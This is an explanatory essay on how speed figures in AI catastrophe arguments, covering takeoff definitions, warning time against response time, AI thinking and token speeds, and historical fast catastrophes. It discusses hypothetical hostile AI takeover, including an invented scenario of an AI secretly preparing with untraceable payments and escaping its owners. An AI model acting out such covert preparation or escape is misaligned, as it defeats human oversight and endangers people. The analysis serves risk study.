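# Speed as a factor in AI risk: how quickly a hostile system could act, and how much time people would have to respond

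## What does "speed" mean in arguments about AI risk?

Some researchers argue that a future AI system could cause a global catastrophe, up to and including human extinction, by acting against the interests of people. Their arguments depend on how capable such a system would be, and many depend as well on how quickly it could act. A hostile system that needed ten years to do its damage would leave governments ten years in which to find it and shut it down. A system that needed an afternoon would leave them almost nothing. ("Hostile" describes conduct in this literature: the system works against people, for whatever reason, and need not hate anyone.)

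People who disagree about speed are often talking about different things. The word can mean how fast AI improves, how fast an AI thinks, how long it needs to prepare an attack, how long the attack lasts, or how fast new technology changes daily life. These timescales can differ by a factor of several hundred within a single catastrophe scenario.

### Takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of this debate, adds that the system must also be "capable enough to control the fate of civilization" for takeoff to end. This condition affects timing because a system could outthink everyone on Earth for months before it had the money, access or equipment to take control.

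*Takeoff*, part of an online textbook on AI safety, distinguishes how long takeoff lasts from when it starts, which researchers discuss as "timelines". Someone could expect human-level AI in 2060 followed by a one-week takeoff, or human-level AI next year followed by thirty years of gradual improvement. The textbook also separates speed from continuity, which is whether abilities rise smoothly or in jumps, and even very rapid progress can be smooth.

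The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. The online chapter summary *Superintelligence 6* explains that the length of the takeoff affects which responses are feasible. In a slow takeoff, people could adapt and deal with trouble as it appeared. In a fast takeoff, Bostrom wrote, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost."

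Other writers use "fast" and "slow" for different lengths of time. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, counts anything from minutes to a couple of weeks as fast, and months to years as slow.

| Usage | Slow or "soft" | Moderate | Fast or "hard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* | decades or centuries | months or years | minutes to days |
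| LessWrong | years or decades | | |
| *Takeoff* | months or years | | hours or days |
| Luuk | months to years | | minutes to a couple of weeks |

A two-year takeoff is therefore moderate for Bostrom and slow for everyone else in the table. Even a "slow" takeoff can be very quick. According to *Takeoff*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano compared slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times faster, which would compress a century of industrialisation into one to ten years. It is safest to read "fast" and "slow" in Bostrom's sense and to ask for a number when anyone else uses them.

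### Where the idea came from

The argument for a rapid takeoff goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and wrote, in a passage that Luuk quotes, that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". Good thought this succession of designs would be fast, but the passage gives no timescale in days or years. In a later definition that is hardly more exact, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) write that human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole.

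The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed his position partly in a long exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). ("Foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff.) Yudkowsky used a bond to explain the feedback loop. If the bond pays $10 of interest a year and the owner spends it, the total received grows linearly, y = m·t, and reaches $30 after three years. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, the rate of growth depends on what has already accumulated, dy/dt = m·y, and the total grows exponentially. An AI that rewrites its own reasoning methods resembles the owner who reinvests, because each improvement helps it find the next.

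The self-improvement loop can also stall. Yudkowsky's example was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler optimises its own code once, gains perhaps 50% in speed and never improves again. He expected self-improvement either to stall like this or to accelerate explosively, and thought anything in between was unlikely.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that self-improvement, once past the critical point where it sustains further improvement, "reaches superintelligence on a timescale of weeks or less" (quoted in Luuk). His *What I Think, If Not Why*, from late that year, gives a looser estimate in serial operations, which are computing steps that each have to wait for the one before. A 2-gigahertz processor completes about 10^15 of these in a week, 10^17 in two years and 10^19 in a century. On that scale he considered everything from a week to a century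 a narrow window, and he wrote that his core argument would still hold if takeoff took two years.

According to the essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a far more gradual process, like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades or centuries.

Bostrom's 2014 book gave the loop a general form, which *Superintelligence 6* reproduces:

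Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While human engineers do all the work, optimization power grows only as fast as laboratories can hire people and buy computers. Once the AI does a large share of the work, its own ability adds to optimization power, the top of the fraction. If optimization power rises in proportion to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, like a bond whose interest is reinvested. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two increases cancel and intelligence grows at a constant rate.

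Bostrom's "minutes, hours, or days" is the time from human-level ability to superintelligence. Yudkowsky's "weeks or less" starts at the critical point of self-improvement, which he thought an AI would probably reach well before it could write its own textbooks on AI theory. The same takeoff could therefore have two lengths, depending on the starting point. Both figures measure growth in ability, though readers often mistake them for estimates of how long an attack would take. People also disagree about whether takeoff will be fast.

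### Advantage, control and warning

Rapid growth worries these writers mainly because it might give the system or its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough that its holder could take control of the world against all opposition. The holder might be a government, a company or an AI. The idea already shapes policy arguments about people as well as hostile machines. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* describes the argument that the United States should be first to acquire sufficiently powerful AI, because whoever gets it first can become the main arbiter of civilisation's future.

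Rapid growth does not necessarily allow one party to dominate the others. In a 2011 debate printed in the same book, Hanson estimated that the world economy grew at least a hundred times faster after each of three past transitions (the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry). Edinburgh was among the first places to industrialise and gained something from it, but it did not take over the world. An intelligence explosion could also be very fast and still leave many competitors roughly level, if they all took part in it.

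Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It does not require a decisive strategic advantage. A system that couldn't overpower anyone might still escape its owners and survive on scattered computers because removing it would be too expensive. Loss of control can also happen long before any catastrophe, or without one.

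A warning shot is a smaller AI incident that alerts people to a larger danger before it arrives. If officials attribute an incident to an ordinary software fault and carry on as before, it does not count as a warning shot, even if it looks alarming in hindsight.

### Speeds other than takeoff

Thinking speed is how many steps of reasoning a system completes per unit of time, compared with a person. A system that reasoned a thousand times faster than a human would fit about nineteen years of thought into a week. It could do that without becoming smarter, so high thinking speed does not imply a takeoff. Hardware speeds exaggerate the gap. Yudkowsky put the limit on human neurons at about 100 steps a second and the speed of the processor in his calculation at two billion, but a computer may need an enormous number of operations for each step of reasoning.

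Preparation time is the time a hostile system needs to gather knowledge, access and resources before it acts openly. People who argue about takeoff tend to leave it out. Luuk, a critic of fast-takeoff arguments, complains that their proponents treat catastrophe after a rapid rise in intelligence as a single mechanism, and breaks it into a chain of conditions. A superintelligent system has to exist. It either has the knowledge it needs or must acquire it, quickly or slowly. It must then turn that knowledge into control over things in the world, again quickly or slowly, and it may misuse that control at once, eventually or never. A takeoff lasting minutes could therefore precede years of preparation, so a single figure for takeoff speed cannot describe every step. The breakdown does not show how long any step would take.

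Strike time is the time from the first openly hostile act to the point of no return, after which no human response could prevent the catastrophe. That point may come well before the worst of the damage, just as a ship taking on water faster than its pumps can remove it may be lost hours before it sinks.

Speed can also mean the pace at which new technology changes society. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by language models and checked by researchers, distinguishes technical capability from deployment and from the transformation of society. It attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive to differing definitions and targets, since one forecaster may be predicting when a machine will be able to do something and another when it will affect society. It adds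 that substantial disagreement remains even among people who share a definition. A laboratory could have a system able to do most office work years before many offices had bought it and reorganised their work around it.

Two further intervals concern the people under threat. Warning time runs from the first sign people could detect to the point of no return. Response time is what people need to notice a threat, confirm it, decide what to do and carry it out. A response can prevent the catastrophe only if people complete it within the warning time. The pace of social change also matters. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects problems to arrive far faster than human institutions are designed to handle, leaving no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

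### One catastrophe with several durations

An invented case makes the differences easier to see.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January, year 1 | A laboratory's AI reaches roughly human-level ability. |
| 1 May, year 2 | The AI, by now well past human level, begins to prepare in secret. |
| 1 October, year 2 | An auditor could notice payments that nobody can explain. |
| 1 January, year 3 | The AI, now superintelligent, acts openly in the morning. By midnight nobody can stop it. |

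In a scenario where takeoff lasts two years, preparation eight months and the strike less than a day, people could fairly disagree about whether the catastrophe was slow or instant, because they would be measuring different intervals. Someone who had followed the AI's progress for the full two years could call it slow, while a minister who first heard of it on the last morning could call it instant. Someone who judged speed by daily life would have seen very little change, since most offices might still be running the software they had in year 1.

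Suppose governments need four months to confirm the auditor's finding, agree on what it means and shut the system down. The warning time is three months, so they are a month too late. If the payments had become visible on 1 August instead, governments would have had five months and finished with a month to spare. If no sign had appeared before the strike, they would have had only hours. The strike takes under a day in all three cases. Its length sets the minimum warning time, because people could detect an open attack, but any warning beyond that depends on what signs are visible during preparation.

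Commenters on *What I Think, If Not Why* argued over the same gap in 2008, assuming Yudkowsky's two-year takeoff. One said that if the AI became visible after a year, the world might have a year left to destroy it. Someone replied that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but not unheard of, and another commenter cited Apple and the hedge funds as organisations that keep secrets fairly well. Someone else asked what such a project would do when an insider threatened to go public.

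## Why might speed be dangerous in itself, apart from capability?

A system could be dangerous because it acts before people can respond, even if it has no ability that people lack. Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart set out this argument in 2024 in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*. (AI Impacts is a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, which here means human extinction or a drastic loss of human influence over the long-run future.)

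### The argument from loss of control

The argument has four premises:

1. Advances in AI may cause very rapid changes in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
2. Faster change gives people less control over events, because they need time to make choices that are better than random.
3. Events could move so fast that people have almost no part in them.
4. If people are not continually involved in choosing the future, it will probably be bad by their standards.

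Control here includes ordinary work such as noticing a problem while it is small, correcting course, preparing for trouble and understanding a situation before acting. A government could keep all its legal powers and still lose control in this sense if every decision it made was about a situation that had already passed.

AI Impacts compares the problem to a car's stopping distance, which is the distance covered while the driver reacts plus the distance covered while braking. At 20 metres a second, a driver who needs one second to react travels 20 metres before braking. If a child steps out 15 metres ahead, the car will reach the child before the driver brakes, however good the brakes are. At 5 metres a second, the same driver would have 10 metres left for braking, which is enough to stop even with poor brakes.

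AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* illustrates the danger of speed with the video game Tetris. As the blocks fall faster, even a very skilled player makes worse moves and eventually runs out of time and loses, although the blocks have not become cleverer. The list has a separate argument about competence, in which people hand decisions to AI because it decides better than they do. Its example there is Henry VI of England, a child king surrounded by abler advisers, who could have had years to consider each decision and still been outmatched.

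AI Impacts distinguishes four versions of the argument, depending on what speeds up. AI systems may act faster than the people whose work they take over. New AI systems may arrive faster than comparably important inventions did in the past. AI may produce other technologies, such as weapons, at an unusual rate. Finally, new technology may change society faster than before. One kind of speed-up can happen without another. For example, a government might face a new kind of weapon every month even if every AI in the country worked at a human pace. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, the only supporter of the argument whom AI Impacts lists, was worried about the pace of AI development rather than a fast attack. In 2021 he wrote that if little time passes between the first serious warning shots and highly capable systems, researchers and decision-makers will have less time to learn from those warnings.

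The fourth premise depends on the system's aims as well as its speed. If a very fast system did what people would have chosen with more time to think, leaving them out of its decisions would do much less harm. Someone who expects AI systems to have good aims could therefore accept the first three premises and reject the conclusion. The fourth premise is easy to accept for a hostile system, so the argument is strongest in that case.

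### Warning time against response time

For a hostile system, the argument rests on the condition that people complete their response within the warning time:

warning time > response time

Suppose an attack produces a visible sign on the day it begins and reaches the point of no return ten days later. People need six days to respond: one to notice the sign, one to confirm it, two to decide and two to act. They finish with four days to spare. Now suppose the attacker carries out the same steps, with the same abilities, in one day. People still need six days, so they are five days too late.

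A more capable but slower system can fail where this one succeeds. Suppose it can defeat defences that the first attacker could not, but needs 60 days to complete its attack and people detect it on day 20. They then have 40 days to respond, so they stop it even if shutting it down takes 15 days.

| Invented attack | Warning time | Response time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 days | 6 days | stopped with 4 days to spare |
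| Same abilities, compressed | 1 day | 6 days | 5 days too late |
| Greater abilities, slower | 40 days | 15 days | stopped with 25 days to spare |

Any speed-up greater than about 1.7 times (ten days divided by six) would have been enough for the original attacker, so it did not need to become ten times faster. Once the attack is too fast for people, more speed gains the attacker nothing. Whether AI thinks a thousand or a million times faster than people might therefore make no difference to the result.

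Capability and speed are also less separate than they appear in the table, because a more capable system might hide its preparations better. If the slow attacker in the table gave itself away on day 50 instead of day 20, people would have ten days of warning but need 15, and they would lose even though the attacker was no faster. People can also respond in time and still fail because they choose the wrong remedy.

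Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, states much the same condition for organisations. Leaders probably cannot deal with a challenge that develops faster than they can notice, understand and react to it. In one of his examples, an empire may lose a rebellious province if soldiers from the capital arrive after the rebels have raised an army or dug in, even though the rebels are no cleverer than the emperor. The usual remedy is to give local governors the power to act on their own.

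Sandberg also gives the flight times of nuclear missiles: about 30 minutes between Moscow and Washington and 5 minutes between Islamabad and Delhi. The shorter flight gives leaders 25 fewer minutes to find out whether a launch was an accident, even though it makes the warhead no more destructive. Sandberg thinks half an hour is just about enough for a call between the two governments.

Slow responses can also cause harm themselves. Sandberg compares this to steering a boat, where someone who corrects too late turns too far and then overcorrects the other way. Officials working from yesterday's reports of a one-day attack might shut down the wrong systems. Sandberg adds that nothing changes if both sides speed up equally, so faster defences could in principle cancel the attacker's advantage.

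In financial markets, fast programs have caused trouble without being especially intelligent or outwitting anyone. According to Sandberg, trading delays fell from seconds around 2000 to milliseconds by 2010. In 2013, oil prices jumped after the Israeli military posted a tweet recalling the Yom Kippur War of 40 years earlier. Trading programs had to react before anyone could check what the tweet meant, because a firm that stopped to check would have traded too late. The result was only a price movement, far from a catastrophe.

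### What faster thinking would mean

An AI could act sooner by thinking faster. *Speed superintelligence*, Pablo's entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. The term is Bostrom's, and his simplest example is a detailed simulation of a human brain running on fast hardware. He estimates, in a passage reproduced in Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), that a simulation running at 10,000 times human speed could read a book in seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

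Bostrom also describes how the world would look to such a mind. At 10,000 times human speed, a friend's dropped teacup would take several hours to reach the carpet. (That is generous. A cup falls one metre in just under half a second, which would feel like about an hour and a quarter.)

Suppose officials hold a one-hour meeting to decide what to do about a suspicious AI. If the AI thinks at 50 times human speed, it has the equivalent of 50 hours to think before they finish, which is more than a working week. At 1,000 times human speed, it has 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks of 40 hours each.

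Thinking faster would not let the AI learn more from the meeting, however. If it listened to people speaking at 150 words a minute, the next word would arrive every 20 seconds by its own sense of time at 50 times human speed, and every 6 minutes 40 seconds at 1,000 times. It could plan in the gaps, but it could not react to a decision the officials had not yet made. Sandberg notes that the slowest participant sets the pace of an interaction, and that nobody can sensibly decide before the necessary information arrives. He thinks this may encourage fast systems to deal mostly with one another and limit their contact with people. Fast thought also does not by itself make physical action fast.

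The AI researcher Andrew Critch illustrates how people might look to a much faster AI with video that, by his account, is slowed about 100 times, so that the people in it hardly seem to move. He points out that transistors, the switches in a computer chip, can fire about 10 million times faster than brain cells. To a mind with that advantage, he argues, people would seem as stationary as plants or rocks. A one-hour meeting of officials would seem to last more than 1,100 years to a mind running at 10 million times human speed.

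The video shows well what a large speed difference would be like, but Critch's ratio exaggerates the difference, as does Yudkowsky's comparison of processors with neurons. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a forum post about the hardware of the time, explains why. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and must finish each token before it can start the next. For a typical large model, each token takes about 200 large calculations in sequence. Each calculation must take at least 100 microseconds for the chip to work efficiently, so a token takes about 20 milliseconds and the model can write about 50 a second. In the time the model takes to produce one token, the clock of the chip in the example, Nvidia's A100, ticks about 28 million times, and a neuron firing 100 times a second would fire twice.

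The post concludes that the models of its day could do far more work in parallel than people but did not think faster in any meaningful sense. The second claim seems too strong. One commenter on the post equated 50 tokens a second with about 20 words a second, compared with roughly one for a person typing quickly. A factor of 20 is far smaller than 10 million, but a factor of 1.7 was enough in the invented attack.

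Future hardware might widen the difference. Another participant calculated that specialised chips could run a model about a million times faster than a brain, but that this would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as one top-end AI chip. Someone replied that this was speculative, partly because signals would take too long to cross so much hardware.

### How fast are the models of 2026?

Output rates in 2026 are not far above the 50 tokens a second in that estimate. *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* gives 78.1 tokens a second for the August 2026 version of the flagship model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. *AI Model Comparison*, an unsigned page and a weaker source, lists about 68 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. At the forum participant's conversion rate, DeepSeek's model writes about 31 words a second, which is about 30 times as fast as a quick typist and 12 times as fast as people talk.

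Tokens per second is a poor measure of how quickly a model finishes a task, because models differ in how many tokens they need. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the same score on its main index. At the settings tested, Astra used about 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable 78,000. If both wrote 80 tokens a second, Astra would write for under 6 minutes per task and Fable for more than 16, nearly three times as long.

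The usual speed figure also leaves out the wait before an answer begins. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* measures output speed only after the first text arrives. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max)* reports that Astra, at its highest setting, takes about 208 seconds to begin its answer, against a median of 15 seconds for comparable models. At 80 tokens a second, a 400-token answer would then take another 5 seconds, so the overall rate would be fewer than two tokens a second.

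Waiting times also depend on how much the model has to read. Epoch AI's *GPT and Claude show different long-context latency scaling* measured the delay before the first token in four models with extended reasoning switched off. Each extra block of input added a longer delay than the one before in two versions of GPT-5.6, but a nearly constant delay in two Claude models. Two models that generate text at the same rate could therefore take very different times to react to a long report.

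Astra spends an average of 19.1 minutes on each task in the index, while the median for comparable models is 12.5 minutes. It also scores far higher than the median model, so more capable models are not always faster. Time per completed task is the more useful number for comparing an AI with a human response, if the work is correct and someone has timed people on the same task.

Running many copies of a model speeds up some tasks more than others. *Superintelligence 5*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working ten times faster finds it ten times sooner, but ten people searching separately find it only a little sooner than one. Sandberg contrasts adding up a long list of numbers, which many processors can share, with predicting the paths of three bodies under gravity, where each step depends on the last. An attacker with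 a thousand copies could search a thousand documents at once, but could not necessarily finish one long chain of reasoning any sooner.

### Does outpacing control mean losing it?

People might be slower than the systems they oversee and still be safe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, compare the interval between important changes to deployed AI systems, τ_AI, with the time needed to assess each change and put adequate controls in place, τ_response. When

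τ_AI < τ_response

the next change arrives before people have dealt with the last. They argue that this mismatch does not show that safeguards are inadequate, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or the developer may hold back the change until controls are ready.

Suppose a company replaces its model every month but needs three months to review each version. At any time, several versions have gone into use before their reviews are finished. If every version can only read a database, none can change the records directly, however often the company replaces the model. A version could still do harm through people who act on what it tells them. If each replacement also comes with new permissions, the backlog is much more serious. Sienicki and Sienicki consider repeated lag worrying when developers deploy important changes before anyone can assess or constrain their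 effects.

The mismatch does not show that the gap between capability and control is widening either. They write the gap as

G = C_AI − C_control

where C_AI stands for what AI systems can do that matters and C_control for people's capacity to evaluate, monitor, restrict and interrupt them. G grows only if C_AI rises faster than C_control. Two small upgrades in a month might add less to C_AI than one slow improvement in monitoring adds to C_control. The sizes of the changes matter as well as their timing, and Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that nobody has a common scale on which to measure both. Even a growing gap might stay within a safe margin for some time, while a constant gap might already be unsafe.

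Their analysis weakens the worry about rapid AI development more than the worry about a rapid attack, because developers can postpone a release but people under attack cannot postpone the attack. Restrictions put in place beforehand can still protect them. Denying a system access to the equipment an attack requires works however long officials take to notice that something is wrong.

AI Impacts objects more broadly that the argument seems to support concern about many technologies and may not help identify the dangerous ones. Railways, telegraphs and electronic trading all made events move faster, and humanity survived them. AI Impacts also finds it unclear whether AI will speed up progress much more than other technologies do, and says the burden of proof should be high for an event as rare as the destruction of humanity.

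The best reply is to apply the condition on warning time to a particular harm. The telegraph carried orders faster, but people still wrote them and decided whether to obey. AI could make those decisions too, and then human reaction time would no longer limit the pace of events. The condition also distinguishes dangerous speed, such as a nuclear missile's five-minute flight, from harmless speed, such as a faster washing machine. But anyone who replies this way gives up the general claim that rapid change is dangerous, and has to show that a specific harm could become irreversible before people could respond. Showing this for extinction takes much more evidence than a jump in the oil price.

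AI Impacts also doubts that a civilisation's survival depends much on deliberate steering. *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, a reply to the AI Impacts list, goes further and describes humanity as a mess of conflicting incentives that nobody really controls. If that is right, a fast AI could not take control of the future from humanity, because humanity never had that control.

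But people can prevent disasters without steering civilisation as a whole. A doctor can report an unfamiliar infection, an engineer can close a cracked bridge, and a bank clerk can stop a strange payment. Each needs time to notice the problem and act, and AI Impacts counts this sort of work as part of control. If faults spread faster than such people could correct them, a society could lose that protection even if nobody had ever been in charge. The objection is stronger against the version of the argument about social change, since people have often failed to direct large social changes even when they had decades to do it.

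## How fast have catastrophes made or spread by people unfolded?

Catastrophes that people cause can unfold within a day. The 1973 coup in Chile succeeded that quickly, a computer worm reached most of its targets in ten minutes in 2003, and a nuclear war could destroy whole countries in an afternoon. Other wars last for years, and epidemics take months to cross the world. People who fear a fast AI attack often contrast it with human-caused catastrophes, which they assume are slow enough for somebody to step in.

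The table gives two intervals for each case. One runs from the first sign of the event until most of the harm is done, and the other is the time in which somebody could still have decided to act. Both involve some judgement, since historians could choose an earlier first sign for almost any of these events. The figures for nuclear war are projections, because no war has been fought with nuclear weapons on both sides.

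| Case | First sign to most of the harm | Time to decide | What limited or stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Russian nuclear war (projected) | hours | about 10 minutes | very little after launch |
| Chilean coup, 1973 | less than a day | hours on the day; 10 weeks after an earlier revolt | nothing on the day |
| Rwandan genocide, 1994 | about 100 days | nearly 3 months between a specific warning and the killing | a rebel army's victory |
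| Holocaust, 1942 peak | about 100 days | years of open persecution, then weeks | few victims remained within reach |
| COVID-19 | about 3 months to spread worldwide; most deaths over 2 years or more | 1 month from the first public report to a global alarm | distancing, immunity and vaccines |
| Climate change | decades to centuries | decades | cuts in emissions, so far incomplete |
| Slammer worm, 2003 | 10 minutes | 6 months to install a repair, then minutes | congested networks and a shortage of new targets |
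| Flash crash, 2010 | 13 minutes | minutes | an automatic 5-second pause, then returning buyers |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | just over 2 hours, with the losses in the last 45 minutes | 89 minutes of unread warnings, then 45 minutes | staff stopped the orders |
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | 78 minutes to spread; days of disruption | 78 minutes | the company withdrew the update |

### Nuclear war

Sandberg gives the missile flight time between Moscow and Washington as half an hour. Some of that time would be spent detecting the launch, checking that it is real, briefing the leader and sending orders to the crews. Common estimates leave the leader about ten minutes to decide, and less if the missiles come from a submarine near the coast.

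A leader does not have to act within those minutes, because submarines could still retaliate after the first explosions. The pressure to hurry comes mainly from the fear of losing missiles on land. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had to decide whether the warning was real before he could be sure. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile launches.

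Most of the destruction in a nuclear war would happen within hours, although many of the deaths might come later. If smoke from burning cities cooled the climate, famine could kill more people over the following years than the explosions did on the first day. Relief efforts might prevent some of these later deaths.

Nuclear war is also an example of how a short attack can depend on long preparation. Governments spent decades building the missiles, submarines and command systems that could destroy another country in a few hours.

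### Mass killing

The genocide in Rwanda was fast, though the killers used simple weapons, including machetes and clubs. *An Epidemiological Perspective on the Investigation of Genocide* (Tammes, 2022) dates the killing of the Tutsi minority from 7 April to mid-July 1994. *Risk factors for homicide victimization in post-genocide Rwanda* puts the death toll at up to 1,000,000 in about 100 days, and other estimates are closer to 800,000.

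The first massacres of the 1994 Rwandan genocide came 86 days after a specific warning. On 11 January, the commander of the UN peacekeepers, Roméo Dallaire, told his headquarters that an informant had been ordered to register the Tutsi in the capital and suspected the purpose was to exterminate them. There was time to respond, but headquarters rejected Dallaire's plan to seize weapons. Two weeks into the genocide, the Security Council could have sent more troops but voted to withdraw most of the peacekeepers.

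The Holocaust lasted for years, but much of the killing happened in one short period. In *Quantifying the Holocaust*, Stone (2019) used railway records to reconstruct Operation Reinhard, the campaign in which the Nazis murdered about 1.7 million Jews from German-occupied Poland in 1942 and 1943. The paper identifies a surge of about 100 days in which they murdered more than 1.47 million Jews, or about 14,700 a day. That was over a quarter of all the Jews they killed in the war. In a shorter article of the same title in The Conversation, Stone gives a rate of about 8,000 people a day for the Rwandan genocide.

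Many social scientists had ranked the Rwandan genocide as faster than the Holocaust. The historian Christopher Browning explains in Live Science's *1.32 Million Jews Were Killed in Just Three Months During the Holocaust* that the average rate of killing in Rwanda was higher than the average over the Holocaust's four main years, but the Holocaust's peak rate, in 1942, was higher than Rwanda's. Six million deaths over four years would average about 4,100 a day, less than a third of the rate during the 1942 peak. Averaging over a whole catastrophe can therefore make it look much slower than it was for most of its victims.

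The Allied governments responded only after that peak in the killing had passed. On 8 August 1942, the World Jewish Congress's representative in Geneva sent a telegram reporting a plan to kill the Jews of German-controlled Europe. The Allies publicly condemned the killing 131 days later, on 17 December. Even a faster response might have saved few people, because no Allied army was close enough to reach the camps.

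Even the 1942 rate is far too slow to cause human extinction. At 14,700 deaths a day, killing eight billion people would take almost 1,500 years, and births would far outnumber the deaths.

### A coup, a pandemic and a warming climate

A coup is a closer parallel to an AI seizing control, because its leaders aim to rule people and can succeed without killing most of their opponents. In Chile, a tank regiment attacked the presidential palace on 29 June 1973, and the army's commander, Carlos Prats, put down the revolt within hours. Prats resigned in August and Augusto Pinochet replaced him. Early on 11 September, the navy seized the port of Valparaíso. The air force bombed the palace around noon, and President Salvador Allende was dead by mid-afternoon. The coup took less than a day, but much of the harm came during the dictatorship that followed, which lasted until 1990. Official commissions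 later counted more than 3,000 people whom it had killed or made disappear.

Biology partly set the pace of COVID-19, because the virus needed days inside one person before it could pass to the next. (Scientists still dispute its origin, but people spread it.) The earliest known patients fell ill in December 2019, and the World Health Organization (WHO) learned of an outbreak in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 December. It declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. By 11 March, when it first called the outbreak a pandemic, 114 countries had reported cases. The WHO later estimated that about 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would be expected in normal years.

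A month's delay in raising the alarm could matter a great deal because infections multiply. If cases double every three days, a week's delay means about five times as many cases. But distancing and, from December 2020, vaccines still let people change the outcome long after the virus had reached most countries.

Climate change is far slower. Science advisers warned the US president about carbon dioxide in 1965, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body on the subject, began work in 1988. From 2011 to 2020, the Earth was about 1.1°C warmer than in the late nineteenth century. Much of the harm is still to come, although governments have had decades to prevent it.

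### Failures of automated systems

Apart from nuclear war and the coup, the fastest events in the table were failures of automated systems, and none was a catastrophe on the scale of the table's other events. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order, as examples of catastrophic harm. The automated failures mostly cost money and disrupted services, but the people watching them could not keep up.

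Slammer was a self-copying program that spread through a flaw in Microsoft database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, 16 doublings would take less than two and a half minutes and turn one infected machine into about 65,000, close to the 75,000 or so that Slammer infected. Each minute of delay would multiply the number of infected machines by about 130. In practice, the worm's own traffic clogged the networks and slowed its growth, and it took up to ten minutes to infect 90% of the vulnerable machines.

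Slammer had no instructions to cause damage, but the congestion it created still led to cancelled flights and failed cash machines. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) explains that many sites began to block its traffic within an hour. The blocking relieved the networks but did not limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every machine it could. Microsoft had released a patch about six months earlier, and anyone who had installed it was safe. Moore and colleagues concluded that only automatic defences could act in time against such a worm.

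On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update through a system designed to give customers frequent, rapid protection against new attacks. By its own account, it released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Although 78 minutes is a quick response for a large organisation, Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed. The failure grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, businesses and government offices, as Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026) reports. Withdrawing the update did not fix computers that had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand, which took days.

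### Two failures in the markets

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered in little more than half an hour. The regulators' joint report, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, dates the start to 2:32 p.m., when a fund company's program began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value tracked an index of large American companies. The program aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster as volume rose. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and almost all the standing offers to buy had disappeared.

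At 2:45:28, the exchange's circuit breaker halted trading in the contract for five seconds. A circuit breaker is a safeguard that automatically stops a process when it crosses a preset limit. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 they were almost back to their earlier level. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with the recovery. The company had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the timing supports its account. The pause did not protect other markets. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 other securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

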